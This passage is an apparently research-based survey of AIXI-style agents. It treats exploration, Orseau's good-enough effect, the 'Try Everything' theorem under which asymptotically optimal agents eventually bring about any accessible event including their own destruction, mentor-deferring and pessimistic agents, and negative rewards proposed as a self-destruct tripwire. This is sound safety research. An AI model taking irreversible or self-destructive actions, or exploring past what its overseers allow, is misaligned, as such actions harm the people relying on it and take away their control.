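A later version of the proof uses an environment $\mu$ with two actions, staying and exploring. Staying gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. Exploring at step $t$ starts a trip that gives no reward and lasts until only a fraction $1/t$ of the agent's discounted future is left. A trip that starts at step 1,000 is therefore worth at most 0.001.

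Suppose AIXI kept making these trips forever. A Bayesian agent learns the true value of the policy it follows, a property that *AIXIjs* (2017) lists as on-policy value convergence, so the value AIXI expects at the start of each trip would fall towards zero. But $\mu$ predicts every percept correctly, so its probability never drops below its prior weight. If that weight is 0.01, AIXI always values staying at 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 or more. Eventually it would value another trip at less than staying, so it would stop making trips permanently.

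A second environment could be identical to the first until after AIXI's last trip, and from then on pay 1 at every step for exploring. AIXI would still stay and collect 0.5 per step forever, when it could get 1. Orseau named this the "good enough effect".

The dogmatic prior needed a specially chosen reference machine, but Orseau's result holds for every prior that gives some weight to each computable environment. Lattimore and Hutter found it surprising, because people normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration against reward in a principled way. AIXI does balance them according to its own beliefs, under which the trips are a bad bet. But any decision to skip them can turn out badly if the environment changes after the agent stops exploring.

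### Adding exploration

Occasional random actions are not enough to repair this. An agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ may never learn about something visible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, because the expected number of explorations at those steps is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Some environments also reward the agent only after a long unbroken run of one action, so it has to explore in bursts. Lattimore and Hutter built a weakly optimal agent for deterministic environments that starts a burst at step $n$ with probability $1/n$ and acts at random for about $\log n$ steps. Between bursts, it goes through a list of hypotheses and acts on the first one that fits its history.

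They also found that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal, because the environment can be a program that runs a copy of the policy and gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent does something else. For some very far-sighted discount functions, no deterministic policy is weakly optimal, because bursts of exploration long enough to be informative take up too much of the agent's life. No deterministic policy is strongly optimal under a computable discount function. Such a policy would have to stop making long exploratory runs at some point, and the environment could change afterwards.

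Later agents use chance or measures of information to decide when to explore. An agent using Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts as if that hypothesis were true. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016), the agent keeps to one hypothesis for an "effective horizon", a period that contains nearly all the weight it gives to future rewards, and then draws again. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, the first 44 steps carry 99% of that weight.

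The agent's probability for the true environment never falls to zero, so it keeps drawing that environment, or hypotheses very like it, and learns how much value the best policy yields. If a hypothesis overestimates the achievable value, the agent finds this out by drawing it and acting on it. Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap to the best possible value shrinks to zero in every environment of the class. This guarantee is weaker than strong optimality because the gap can still widen again on rare occasions.

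In the earlier button model, an expected-utility maximiser left the button alone when the fatal hypothesis B was 4 bits shorter than A. A Thompson sampler draws A with probability 1/17, and presses the button when it does. If nothing else changes the odds, it has a 95% chance of pressing the button within 50 draws.

BayesExp, Tor Lattimore's exploring agent, normally acts like AIXI. Before each action, it calculates how much information it could expect to gain by spending one effective horizon purely on exploration. If that amount exceeds a threshold, it explores for the whole horizon. The threshold falls over time, so smaller and smaller uncertainties are enough to trigger exploration. These bursts of exploration still become rare, because the agent's prior has finite entropy and so there is only a finite amount of information to gain.

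Information gain measures how far an observation moves the agent's probabilities. If B is 4 bits shorter than A, pressing the button shows B with probability 16/17, for a gain of 0.09 bits, and A with probability 1/17, for a gain of 4.09 bits. The average gain is 0.32 bits. It is the same if A is 4 bits shorter than B, so the measure doesn't distinguish a button that is probably safe from one that is probably fatal. When everything else is known and the threshold drops below 0.32 bits, BayesExp presses the button in both cases.

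*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduced the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length, each a plan for gaining as much information as possible over a fixed number of steps. At each step, it may start an expedition or continue an earlier one, with a probability proportional to the information it expects to gain from it. Otherwise it acts like AIXI. Inq never commits to finishing an expedition, so it must choose a ten-step expedition ten separate times to complete it.

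Inq uses a simplicity prior, slightly steeper than the usual one so that its entropy is finite. As the remaining information runs out, the probability of exploring falls to zero. At that point no expedition of any length can be informative, so Inq must already predict the results of every course of action accurately and can pick the best. The proof shows that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, provided that it doesn't become more and more far-sighted. The earlier impossibility result doesn't apply because Inq acts partly at random, so its probability of exploring can approach zero while it still explores infinitely often.

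### Mazes without traps

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested AIXI and several related agents in small mazes. In most experiments the maze was a 10-by-10 grid with one reward dispenser. The agent lost 1 point for walking over an empty cell and 10 for bumping into a wall, and received 100 with probability 0.75 at each step on the dispenser. It could perceive only its rewards and which of the four neighbouring cells were walls. Its best strategy was to find the dispenser and stay there, which earned an average of 75 points per step.

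Nobody can run AIXI, so the experimenters made large approximations. They replaced the set of all programs with a small class of mazes, but even these were too numerous to list. A 6-by-6 grid with two kinds of cell has $2^{36}$, or about 70 billion, possible layouts. One version of the agent knew the layout and was uncertain only about the dispenser's location, which left 100 hypotheses. Another kept a separate estimate for each cell and could also be uncertain about the walls and the number of dispensers. All agents looked only six steps ahead and estimated the value of each action from 600 simulated futures. The scores were averages over 50 runs.

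AIXI scored significantly higher with the second model, because it had more to learn and so explored more. With the first, finding the dispenser eliminated every other hypothesis, and the agent then stayed put. With both, it had mostly stopped exploring after about 150 steps. In a larger maze with several dispensers, it settled at a poor one and never found a better one in the part it hadn't visited. This looks like Orseau's effect on a small scale, though an agent that plans only six steps ahead has little reason to make long trips anyway.

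Thompson sampling did worse than AIXI, despite its better guarantee. The Thompson sampling agent drew a hypothesis about the dispenser's location, walked there and waited, which is a slow way to search. If the location was more than six steps away, it was beyond the planning horizon and the agent wandered. When both agents had a ten-step horizon and the same computing time, the gap narrowed, because Thompson sampling plans with one hypothesis at a time, which takes less computation.

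Aslanides and colleagues also tested three agents that value only knowledge. Two seek improbable percepts, so they can keep watching a source of random noise forever. The third values information gain. It found the dispenser early, ignored it, and had explored more than 90% of its maze by step 440.

Another agent always acted on the simplest hypothesis that it had not yet refuted. All the mazes had programs of the same length, so "simplest" meant first in a list that ran through the cells row by row from the agent's starting corner. In mazes where the dispenser always gave a reward, this agent did much better than AIXI with equal weights on all locations, which often went deep into the maze before it had checked all the nearby cells. The list order helped because the early cells happened to be a short walk from the start, whereas a list that began at the opposite corner would have sent the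 agent to distant cells first.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter ran Inq in similar mazes. On a 10-by-10 grid it performed about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling, and on a 20-by-20 grid it matched BayesExp and beat Thompson sampling. Nothing in these mazes could permanently harm an agent. It lost a few points by exploring and could always walk back.

### Trying everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* examines what happens when permanent harm is possible. Its theorem relies on a "No Heaven" assumption that no course of action in the true environment has a value that approaches the maximum of 1. The agent can still receive the highest reward infinitely often, as long as it doesn't receive it nearly all the time. The agent does not know that the assumption holds.

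The main step is a lemma called "Try Everything". If a program can recognise a kind of situation and that kind keeps recurring, then for any computable policy and any number of steps, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, follow the policy for that many steps from such a situation infinitely often.

The simplest case is a single action, such as pressing a red button that is always within reach. Suppose the agent presses it nine times and never again. A second environment could behave exactly like the real one until the tenth press, then give a reward of 1 forever. This environment is computable because its program needs only the real environment's program and a counter, and it is consistent with the agent's whole history. In it, the agent could achieve a value of 1 at any time after the ninth press by pressing the button again. Because it never does, it gets only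 what the real environment provides, which the No Heaven assumption keeps below 1. The gap does not shrink to zero, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal. The same argument works for any other finite number of presses, and induction extends it to longer sequences of actions.

This imagined heaven is the opposite of the hell in the dogmatic prior, but both copy the known world until the agent does one particular thing. Hell needs a large weight in the dogmatic prior to determine what the agent does, whereas any weight above zero is enough for heaven. The agent may consider it absurd that the tenth press will bring endless reward when the first nine brought nothing, and a simplicity prior would usually give that possibility little weight. The agent still has to press, because its guarantee covers every computable environment, including this one.

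The rest of the proof is short. The theorem calls an event accessible infinitely often if recognisable opportunities for it keep arising, and at each of them some fixed computable policy would bring it about within a fixed number of steps with at least some probability $\varepsilon$. By the lemma, the agent follows that policy at infinitely many of these opportunities. The probability that the event still hasn't happened after $n$ separate attempts is at most

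$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, this probability is less than 1% after 500 attempts, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. So with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, covering only events whose opportunities arise at a positive fraction of all steps.

Suppose the event is the agent's destruction. Then the agent will be destroyed unless destruction becomes inaccessible to it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call this inaccessibility incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities before it could no longer find a way to destroy itself. They compare it to a mental hospital, where staff know that a patient could use even a pen to kill themselves. The term wouldn't suit a chess program, which has no way to destroy itself but isn't impaired by that.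 The proof applies to every event, so it doesn't depend on how destruction is defined.

The theorem therefore applies to good events too. If a cure for some disease stayed within the agent's reach, the agent would eventually find it. But the theorem does not determine when events happen or in what order, and destruction can put everything else out of reach.

Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything in this sense, even in environments where the No Heaven assumption fails. Orseau showed that AIXI, though Bayes-optimal, is not asymptotically optimal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

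### Why a trapped agent counts as optimal

An agent can destroy itself and still satisfy a guarantee of optimal behaviour, because the guarantee compares it with the best policy from its current position. In a trap where every future reward is 0, the agent's value equals the best possible value, since both are 0. Lattimore and Hutter pointed this out when they introduced the definitions, and Cohen, Catt and Hutter note that an agent which kills itself at the first step would satisfy the guarantee.

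A stricter standard is regret, which compares the agent's reward with that of the best policy for the actual environment. Suppose an agent must press one of two levers at its first step. In one possible environment, the left lever leads to a reward of 1 forever and the right lever to 0 forever. In the other, the rewards are swapped.

| The agent presses left | Left is the good lever | Right is the good lever |
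|---|---|---|
| Reward per step afterwards | 1 | 0 |
| Best possible from its new position | 1 | 0 |
| Best possible from the beginning | 1 | 1 |

The agent is asymptotically optimal in both environments, whichever lever it presses. Pressing the left lever makes its regret grow by 1 at every step in the second environment, and pressing the right lever does the same in the first. No agent can guarantee low regret in both, so a guarantee of low regret requires an assumption that rules out traps. Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling's regret per step shrinks to zero, but only if the agent can recover from its mistakes.

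Much of the theory of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, assumes that an agent can reach every state from every other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter argue that this is worse than an ordinary simplification. An algorithm designed for one kind of noise in its data usually does only a little worse with another kind, but an algorithm designed for a world where every mistake is reversible may fail completely the first time one isn't.

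### Letting a mentor explore

The proposed alternative is an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose the next action. The mentor might be a human or another program. When it isn't exploring, Mentee maximises expected reward as AIXI does.

Mentee has a prior over environments and another over policies the mentor might be following. It defers to the mentor when it expects to learn a lot about either. The probability of deferring at any step is

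$$\beta=\sum_{m\ge 1}\;\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Bigl\{1,\;\frac{\eta}{m}V_{m,k}\Bigr\}$$

Here $V_{m,k}$ is the information Mentee expects from a period of $m$ steps under the mentor's control that began $k$ steps ago, and the constant $\eta$ sets how readily Mentee defers. The fractions add up to 1/2 for periods of one step, 1/6 for two steps, 1/12 for three and so on, and the total over all lengths is 1. $\beta$ is 1, so that the mentor always acts, if Mentee expects to learn a great deal from periods of every length, and 0 if it expects to learn nothing.

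Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove two results about Mentee, assuming that it doesn't become ever more far-sighted and that the mentor's true policy is among those it considers. The first is that its probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero, by the same finite-information argument that applies to Inq. The second is that, in the limit, its value is at least as high as the mentor's would be. When watching the mentor no longer teaches it anything, Mentee must already know what following the mentor's policy would bring, so it would notice if it were consistently doing worse.

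The second guarantee has the same gap as asymptotic optimality, because it too is measured from the agent's current position. If Mentee falls into a trap, the guarantee still holds, because its mentor could do no better from there. Mentee doesn't have to try everything, but it could still fall into a trap, since it acts on its own predictions when it isn't deferring, and these may be wrong about actions its mentor never took. Its inventors acknowledge this and claim only that its exploration is safe to the extent that the mentor is.

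One experiment tested Mentee, an agent that can defer to a mentor, on a 10-by-10 grid with traps. The reward dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. All agents had a discount factor of 0.99, looked six steps ahead and used 1,200 simulated futures per decision. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher than its mentor and three other agents: Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq. Those three explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor on about 7% of steps.

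The agents' prior explains much of this result. It made each unknown cell equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. Even if every cell without a trap paid 1 forever, stepping into an unknown one would be worth at most

$$0.25\times(-30)+0.75\times 1=-6.75$$

per step. A Bayes-optimal agent that planned perfectly would never enter an unknown cell under this prior. It would survive and probably earn nothing. The three exploring agents went in because their rules require it, and Mentee learned which cells were safe by watching where the mentor walked. The comparison didn't include a plain Bayes-optimal agent, so it shows the advantage of a mentor over forced exploration, but not by how much Mentee would have beaten an agent that simply stayed cautious.

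### Accepting ignorance or finding a guide

Cohen, Catt and Hutter conclude that artificial agents may need something like parenting. Parents try to give a child surroundings where she can recover from her mistakes, so that she might break an arm but not her neck. By the time she leaves home, she should know enough to recognise which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate.

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader asked why the researchers, who had defended AIXI's decision to stop exploring, didn't recommend Bayes-optimality instead of asymptotic optimality. As a child, one of the three researchers had wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing something enormous. An expected-utility maximiser could also decide not to jump, but it would have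 no reason to be bothered by leaving the question unsettled.

Hutter proved that if any policy can approach the best possible value in every environment of a class, whatever has happened so far, then the Bayes-optimal policy for that class does so too. A Bayesian agent therefore needs no extra exploration when complete learning is possible from any starting point.

One of the researchers replied that we can say little in general about how much a Bayesian agent will explore or learn, because that depends on its prior. Such an agent probably balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but it isn't guaranteed to find the right balance. The researcher added that the two proposals are compatible, since the simplest kind of parented agent is a Bayesian reasoner whose parents would steer it towards situations where it can learn without taking large risks.

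Another participant thought that some exploration is safe without a guide. People try unfamiliar foods without knowing whether they will like them, because they are already confident the food won't poison them. An agent with a good model of its world could likewise look for open questions whose possible answers are all harmless. This only works if the model is right about what is harmless, and an agent that starts with only a simplicity prior doesn't yet have such a model. It could get one from a mentor or from early experiments, but it would run those experiments when it knows least.

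Cohen, Catt and Hutter point out that a mentor may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if the agent began one. If a mentor could recognise every such danger, they think it would be better to simply let the mentor veto the agent's actions.

The theorem doesn't settle this disagreement, because it concerns agents that must succeed in every computable environment, and neither side defends that requirement. Only that requirement forces an agent to press the red button a tenth time. If its designers drop the requirement, the agent can treat the imagined heaven as improbable and leave the button alone. Another participant made the same point in everyday terms, objecting that people needn't explore so exhaustively because they know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow. The researcher answered that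 more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. A Bayes-optimal agent's prior determines how it makes that choice, and therefore how reckless or timid it is, but the agent never has to run a dangerous experiment merely to rule out a hypothesis it considers absurd.

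## Death, missing predictions and worst-case valuation

The button model assigned a utility of 0 to the agent's destruction. AIXI's formula has no term for destruction, but some programs in its prior stop producing percepts, and the formula implicitly assigns a value to that. Depending on where the designer sets zero on the reward scale, this value can make the agent protect its life or end it.

### Programs that stop

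A program can stop producing percepts by halting or by starting a computation that never ends. For example, it might search for a whole number with a certain property before it outputs the next percept. If no such number exists, it never outputs that percept.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will halt. As Wyeth and Hutter explain, no algorithm can pick out the programs that compute proper probability distributions either, so the prior has to include the defective ones. A program that has been silent for a billion steps may still output something at the next, so waiting doesn't settle whether it is defective. Admitting only programs that somebody has proved will keep producing output always leaves out some computable environments.

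The agent's probabilities for its next percept can therefore add up to less than 1. After a history $h$ and an action $a$, the semimeasure loss is

$$L(h,a)=1-\sum_e \xi(e\mid h,a)$$

where $\xi$ is the agent's mixture of hypotheses and $e$ runs over the possible percepts. If hypotheses with 3/4 of the weight predict some percept and the rest stop, the loss is 1/4.

The loss affects how the agent values its future. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* considers an agent that dies after two steps. One definition of value counts only futures that continue, so it excludes the rewards from those two steps. The recursive definition multiplies each reward by the probability that the agent receives it. Leike and Hutter used this definition to make an approximation of AIXI limit computable. The two definitions differ only when some probability is missing, and the calculations below use the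 recursive one.

### Missing probability as the chance of death

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret the semimeasure loss as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. They define death as receiving no more percepts and taking no more actions. A policy chooses each action in response to a history that ends in a percept, so if the next percept never arrives, the agent can never act again.

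They prove that this kind of death is equivalent to falling into a trap where every reward is 0. For any environment with missing probability, they construct another that never stops. Wherever the original might stop, the new environment produces a "death percept" with the same probability, then repeats it forever with a reward of 0. Every policy has the same value in both environments, because rewards of 0 add nothing to a sum. Although nobody chose this value, AIXI therefore acts as if death gave a reward of 0 at every later step.

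### Subtracting 3 from every reward

Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 offers a reward of 2, but half the time it ends the history before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$.

An agent that always takes action 1 gets 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always takes action 2 receives the reward at step $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$, so its value is 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3. The safe policy is better. Now suppose the designer subtracts 3 from every reward:

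| Policy | Original reward | Value | New reward | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Always action 2 | 2 | 2/3 | −1 | −1/3 |

The dangerous policy is now better, because an early death spares the agent most of the negative rewards. Subtracting 3 from each reward lowers a policy's value by 3 times the weight of the steps the agent expects to survive. This weight is 1 for the safe policy and 1/3 for the dangerous one, so the safe policy's value falls by 3 and the dangerous policy's by 1.

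A much smaller shift is enough to reverse the order. If the designer subtracts $c$ from each reward, the safe policy is worth $1-c$ and the dangerous one $\tfrac23-\tfrac c3$, so the dangerous policy is worth more once $c$ exceeds 1/2. With $c=0.6$, the rewards are 0.4 and 1.4. Both are still positive, but the dangerous policy is worth about 0.47 and the safe one 0.4.

Subtracting the same number from every utility does not normally change a choice, but here it applies only to rewards the agent receives while alive and leaves death at 0. If the designer adds an explicit death state with a reward of −3, the dangerous policy is worth −1/3 − 3 × 2/3 = −7/3. This is less than −2, so the policies return to their original order.

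A similar shift removes all of the agent's caution in the button model if the fatal hypothesis B is a program that stops. Subtracting 1 from each reward makes the safe action worth −0.1 and a working button worth 0, but a program that stops still yields 0. Pressing is worth 0 under both hypotheses, so the agent presses the button however likely it is to die.

Martin and colleagues prove two general results about an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some available action has a value above 0, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

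Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a safeguard, because an agent that received them would try to destroy itself once it was competent enough to find a way, instead of improving itself without limit. Other proposed tripwires require designers to specify a condition that the agent must not violate, and a clever agent might get around it. But Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that designing a relatively safe way for it to destroy itself would be a significant challenge.

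### What survivors come to believe

AIXI has to estimate its risk of death from experience, but it can never observe its own death. An environment with a 10% risk of death at every step has a safe counterpart that makes the same predictions, with the probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the risky environment against the safe one by 0.9.

Suppose the risky version is 10 bits shorter, so the odds start at 1,024 to 1 in its favour. After the agent has survived 66 steps, the odds are about even. If the environment is risky, only about one agent in a thousand lives that long, but by Bayes' rule the survivors have good reason to doubt the danger. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect, because the agent only sees histories in which it is alive.

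"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" proves that the odds an agent assigns to a risky environment against its safe version never rise while the agent lives, and that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death at the next step approaches zero, whatever the true risk. The second result applies only to agents that live forever, and no agent survives a constant 10% risk forever. But the first holds at every step, so an AIXI that has survived several risky experiments by luck will consider the next one of the same kind safer than it is.

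AIXI loses its caution about risks it has repeatedly survived, but can stay cautious indefinitely about a risk it never takes. In another example, one action is always safe and the other is to jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it gets no evidence about jumping. It becomes certain that it will not die on the path it is taking, but may go on believing that the fall would kill it.

### Missing probability as ignorance

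Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. A program that stops may just have failed as a predictor. It might stop at a step that is easy to describe, such as step $2^{20}$, even though nothing threatens the agent. A program can also represent the destruction of the agent's machine without stopping, by outputting darkness and zero reward from then on.

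They propose reading the missing probability as ignorance. The agent then has a credal set, which contains every probability distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. Suppose the agent's hypotheses give probability 0.5 to a good percept worth 1 and 0.3 to a poor percept worth 0.4, and leave 0.2 unassigned. In the credal set, the probability of the good percept ranges from 0.5 to 0.7. Here are three ways to treat the missing 0.2:

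| Treatment | Expected value | After subtracting 1 from both payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| Worst case: all 0.2 goes to the poor percept | 0.70 | −0.30 |
| Rescaling: good 5/8, poor 3/8 | 0.775 | −0.225 |

Under worst-case valuation or rescaling, subtracting 1 from every payoff lowers the value by exactly 1, so it can't change a choice. If we read the missing probability as the probability of death, the value falls by only 0.8.

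The worst-case value is known as the Choquet integral, after the mathematician Gustave Choquet. For a bounded utility function $f$ and a semimeasure $\nu$, it is the lowest expected utility in the credal set, which is written $\text{Core}(\nu)$:

$$\oint f\,d\nu=\min_{p\,\in\,\text{Core}(\nu)}\int f\,dp$$

When $f$ is never negative, one can calculate it without searching the set:

$$\oint f\,d\nu=\int_0^\infty \nu(f\ge b)\,db$$

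In the example, the payoff is certain to be at least 0.4, and the semimeasure assigns a probability of 0.5 to the payoff reaching any higher level up to 1. The integral is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, as in the table.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that if no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward, the Choquet integral of the total discounted reward equals AIXI's ordinary recursive value. The worst continuation of any history is then zero reward forever, which is worth the same as death. The equality can fail when rewards are negative, because death, which is worth 0, is then better than living on. In general, no Choquet integral of this kind can reproduce the values that the death interpretation gives.

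The perilous environment shows that worst-case valuation isn't always cautious. Its only rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation after the program stops gives 1 per step. The dangerous policy is then worth 4/3 and the safe one 1. Subtracting 3 from every reward makes them worth −5/3 and −2. The shift no longer reverses the order, but the agent prefers the dangerous policy both times. If 0 were also a possible reward, the dangerous policy would be worth 2/3 before the shift and −7/3 after it, so the agent would prefer the safe policy in both cases. The agent's caution therefore depends on the worst reward the designer lists as possible, even if the environment never gives it.

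Wyeth and Hutter also prove that the Choquet integral of a non-negative utility function is an ordinary expected utility for an agent that assigns each history that ends early the value of its worst possible continuation. Taking the minimum over a set of distributions is therefore consistent with expected utility in this case, although it looks like a departure from it. The two interpretations differ only in the value they give to histories that end early. A designer who adopts the death interpretation and replaces rewards with a general utility function has to choose those values directly.

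The Choquet value is also easier to approximate. If the utility function is continuous and a program can approximate it from below, with better and better lower bounds, a program can approximate the Choquet value the same way. In general this fails for the death interpretation with negative rewards. The 2026 revision of the paper adds that this property doesn't directly improve on Leike and Hutter's result that an agent within $\varepsilon$ of AIXI is limit computable, since their proof needs only a weaker one. The property can help prove that AIXI*tl*, Hutter's computable version, converges, but this also depends on the strength of the system in which AIXI*tl* searches for proofs.

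Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance by itself is no reason to expect the worst. They suggest looking instead for a well-justified way to rescale the probabilities. The most common proposal is Solomonoff's method, which, roughly, ignores the silent programs at each step. An agent cannot steer towards good outcomes that it cannot predict, so what happens will probably be worse than what it could have arranged. This argues for some pessimism, but only for expecting an ordinary, unplanned outcome, which is usually much better than the worst possible one.

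### The worst of the probable hypotheses

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent applies the worst case to a collection of whole hypotheses, the most probable ones that together cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of its belief. This is a real departure from expected utility, because a hypothesis counts fully if it is in the collection and not at all if it is outside. With $\beta=0.95$, the agent makes these choices in the button model:

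| Case | Probability that the button works | Expected-utility maximiser | Pessimistic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shorter by 4 bits, safe action worth 0.1 | 0.941 | Press | Safe action |
| A shorter by 4 bits, safe action worth 0.9 | 0.941 | Press | Safe action |
| A shorter by 5 bits, safe action worth 0.999 | 0.970 | Safe action | Press |

In the first two rows, the agent gives hypothesis A less than 95% of its belief, so it includes B and values pressing at 0. In the first row, this means it turns down a very good gamble. In the last row, A alone has 97% of its belief, so the agent ignores B and accepts a 3% chance of losing everything to gain 0.001. A moderately pessimistic agent can therefore be more reckless than an expected-utility maximiser.

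Cohen and Hutter's guarantee against unprecedented events requires much more pessimism. For an event $E$, their proof uses a hypothesis $\mu_E$ like the ones that make Ebtekar and Cohen's agent cautious. It copies the true environment until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. While $\mu_E$ is in the collection, any action that would cause $E$ has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does something else or defers to a mentor. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause $E$ is at most

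$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the hypothesis's prior weight. If $\mu_E$ takes 100 bits to describe, its weight is $2^{-100}$, and keeping the risk below 1% requires $1-\beta$ to be less than about $10^{-32}$.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could first act alone for a long time, until the agent has identified its environment almost completely. The remaining penalty then comes roughly from the extra bits needed to add the event to the description. If 20 bits are needed, $1-\beta$ has to be below about $10^{-8}$, which is still far stricter than 95% pessimism.

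The agent uses Thompson sampling to draw one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor. It defers if the mentor's policy would do better in the sampled world than the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every option has a worst-case value of 0. Cohen and Hutter prove the same two results as for Mentee, that the agent defers less and less often and that in the limit it does at least as well as its mentor.

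A pessimistic agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a coin to choose between heads, which pays 1, and tails, which pays 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time. Pessimism doesn't prevent this, because the mentor has already chosen heads and so the action is not new.

This caution has serious drawbacks. The agent needs a mentor, its performance guarantees hold only in the limit, and its policy is computable only with very simple classes of hypotheses. The agent also avoids being the first to cause a good event as reliably as a bad one. Cohen and Hutter note that Chris Gaskett found in experiments from 2003 that always assuming the worst possible return, a more extreme kind of pessimism, did more harm than good.

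### Fear of simple disasters

Economists have recently combined worst-case reasoning with a different kind of simplicity. Fudenberg and Mudekereza (2026), in *Complexity and Misspecification*, describe an agent that suspects its models are wrong and worries most about simple ways in which they could fail. If the agent's model gives the outcomes of an action the distribution $q$, it values the action at

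$$\min_p\Bigl\{E_p[u]+\frac1\lambda R(p\,\|\,q)+\mu H(p)\Bigr\}$$

Here $p$ is a distorted distribution that an imaginary adversary chooses to make the action look bad, and $E_p[u]$ is the expected utility under it. $R(p\,\|\,q)$ measures how far $p$ departs from the agent's model. $H(p)$ is the entropy of $p$, which is low when $p$ concentrates on a few outcomes. A larger $\lambda$ means the agent trusts its model less, and a larger $\mu$ makes the adversary prefer more concentrated distortions. Simplicity here is a property of $p$ and is unrelated to program length.

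Suppose a risky action pays 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, while a safe one always pays 0.55. The agent models the outcome of the safe action as a fair coin flip that doesn't affect the payoff. With $\lambda=1$, the formula gives:

| $\mu$ | Feared chance that the risky action succeeds | Value of risky action | Value of safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.462 | 0.584 | 0.550 |
| 0.4 | 0.437 | 0.860 | 0.827 |
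| 0.95 | 0.045 | 1.202 | 1.208 |

An ordinary expected-utility maximiser takes the risky action, because its expected utility is 0.7 and the safe action's is 0.55. The agent with $\mu=0.95$ takes the safe action. The adversary can make the risky action look bad with a very simple distribution under which it almost always fails. No distortion can lower the safe action's payoff, so that action's coin stays fair, and the formula adds $\mu$ times the coin's entropy to the action's value. This effect doesn't always change the choice. With a safe payoff of 0.4, as in Fudenberg and Mudekereza's own example, the risky action stays ahead for every $\mu\ge0$.

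The bonus for the safe action comes from a coin that doesn't affect its payoff. If the agent instead believed this coin would land heads 99% of the time, the safe action would be worth only 0.56 at $\mu=0.95$, and the agent would take the risk. An expected-utility maximiser would ignore the coin. Fudenberg and Mudekereza rule out such cases in their main theorem by assuming that, whenever the risky action is at least as attractive, the feared distribution for the safe action is more spread out.

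They use this sensitivity to explain why investors prefer domestic shares. Suppose a domestic and a foreign asset have the same chance of a loss, but the domestic losses are spread evenly over many scenarios and the foreign ones occur mostly in a single crisis. The agent values the domestic asset more highly when $0 < \mu < 1/\lambda$. Under a simplicity prior, splitting a disaster into many detailed variants leaves its total weight roughly unchanged, but in this model the split reduces the disaster's effect on the agent's valuation.

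The agent's distrust of its models rises when they fit the data badly and falls when they fit well. Without complexity aversion, this can produce endless cycles. Fudenberg and Mudekereza describe a central bank that lets its currency float, forecasts badly and retreats to a fixed exchange rate. During the calm that follows, its models appear to work again, so it returns to the float. They prove that, under their assumptions, strong enough complexity aversion ends the cycles and the agent settles on the safe action. If one of the agent's models is correct, its distrust fades and its valuations approach ordinary expected utility.

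Settling on the safe action raises the agent's long-run payoff only if that action is better than the risky one, as in the cases where Fudenberg and Mudekereza find a benefit. If the risky action is better, the agent loses the difference in payoff at every step and no longer takes the action that could reveal its mistake.

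## Small probabilities of enormous payoffs

In the button model every utility lay between 0 and 1, so a hypothesis with a probability of one in a million could change an expected utility by at most a millionth. If utility has no upper limit, an extremely improbable hypothesis can still determine what the agent does. A simplicity prior doesn't prevent this, because a short program can produce an enormous number.

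### Short programs for large numbers

Each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight, so a payoff that more than doubles with each extra bit grows faster than the weight shrinks. Suppose that under some hypotheses an action yields a payoff equal to a tower of tens, and that stating such a hypothesis takes 100 bits plus one bit for each level of the tower:

| Levels | Payoff | Weight | Payoff × weight |
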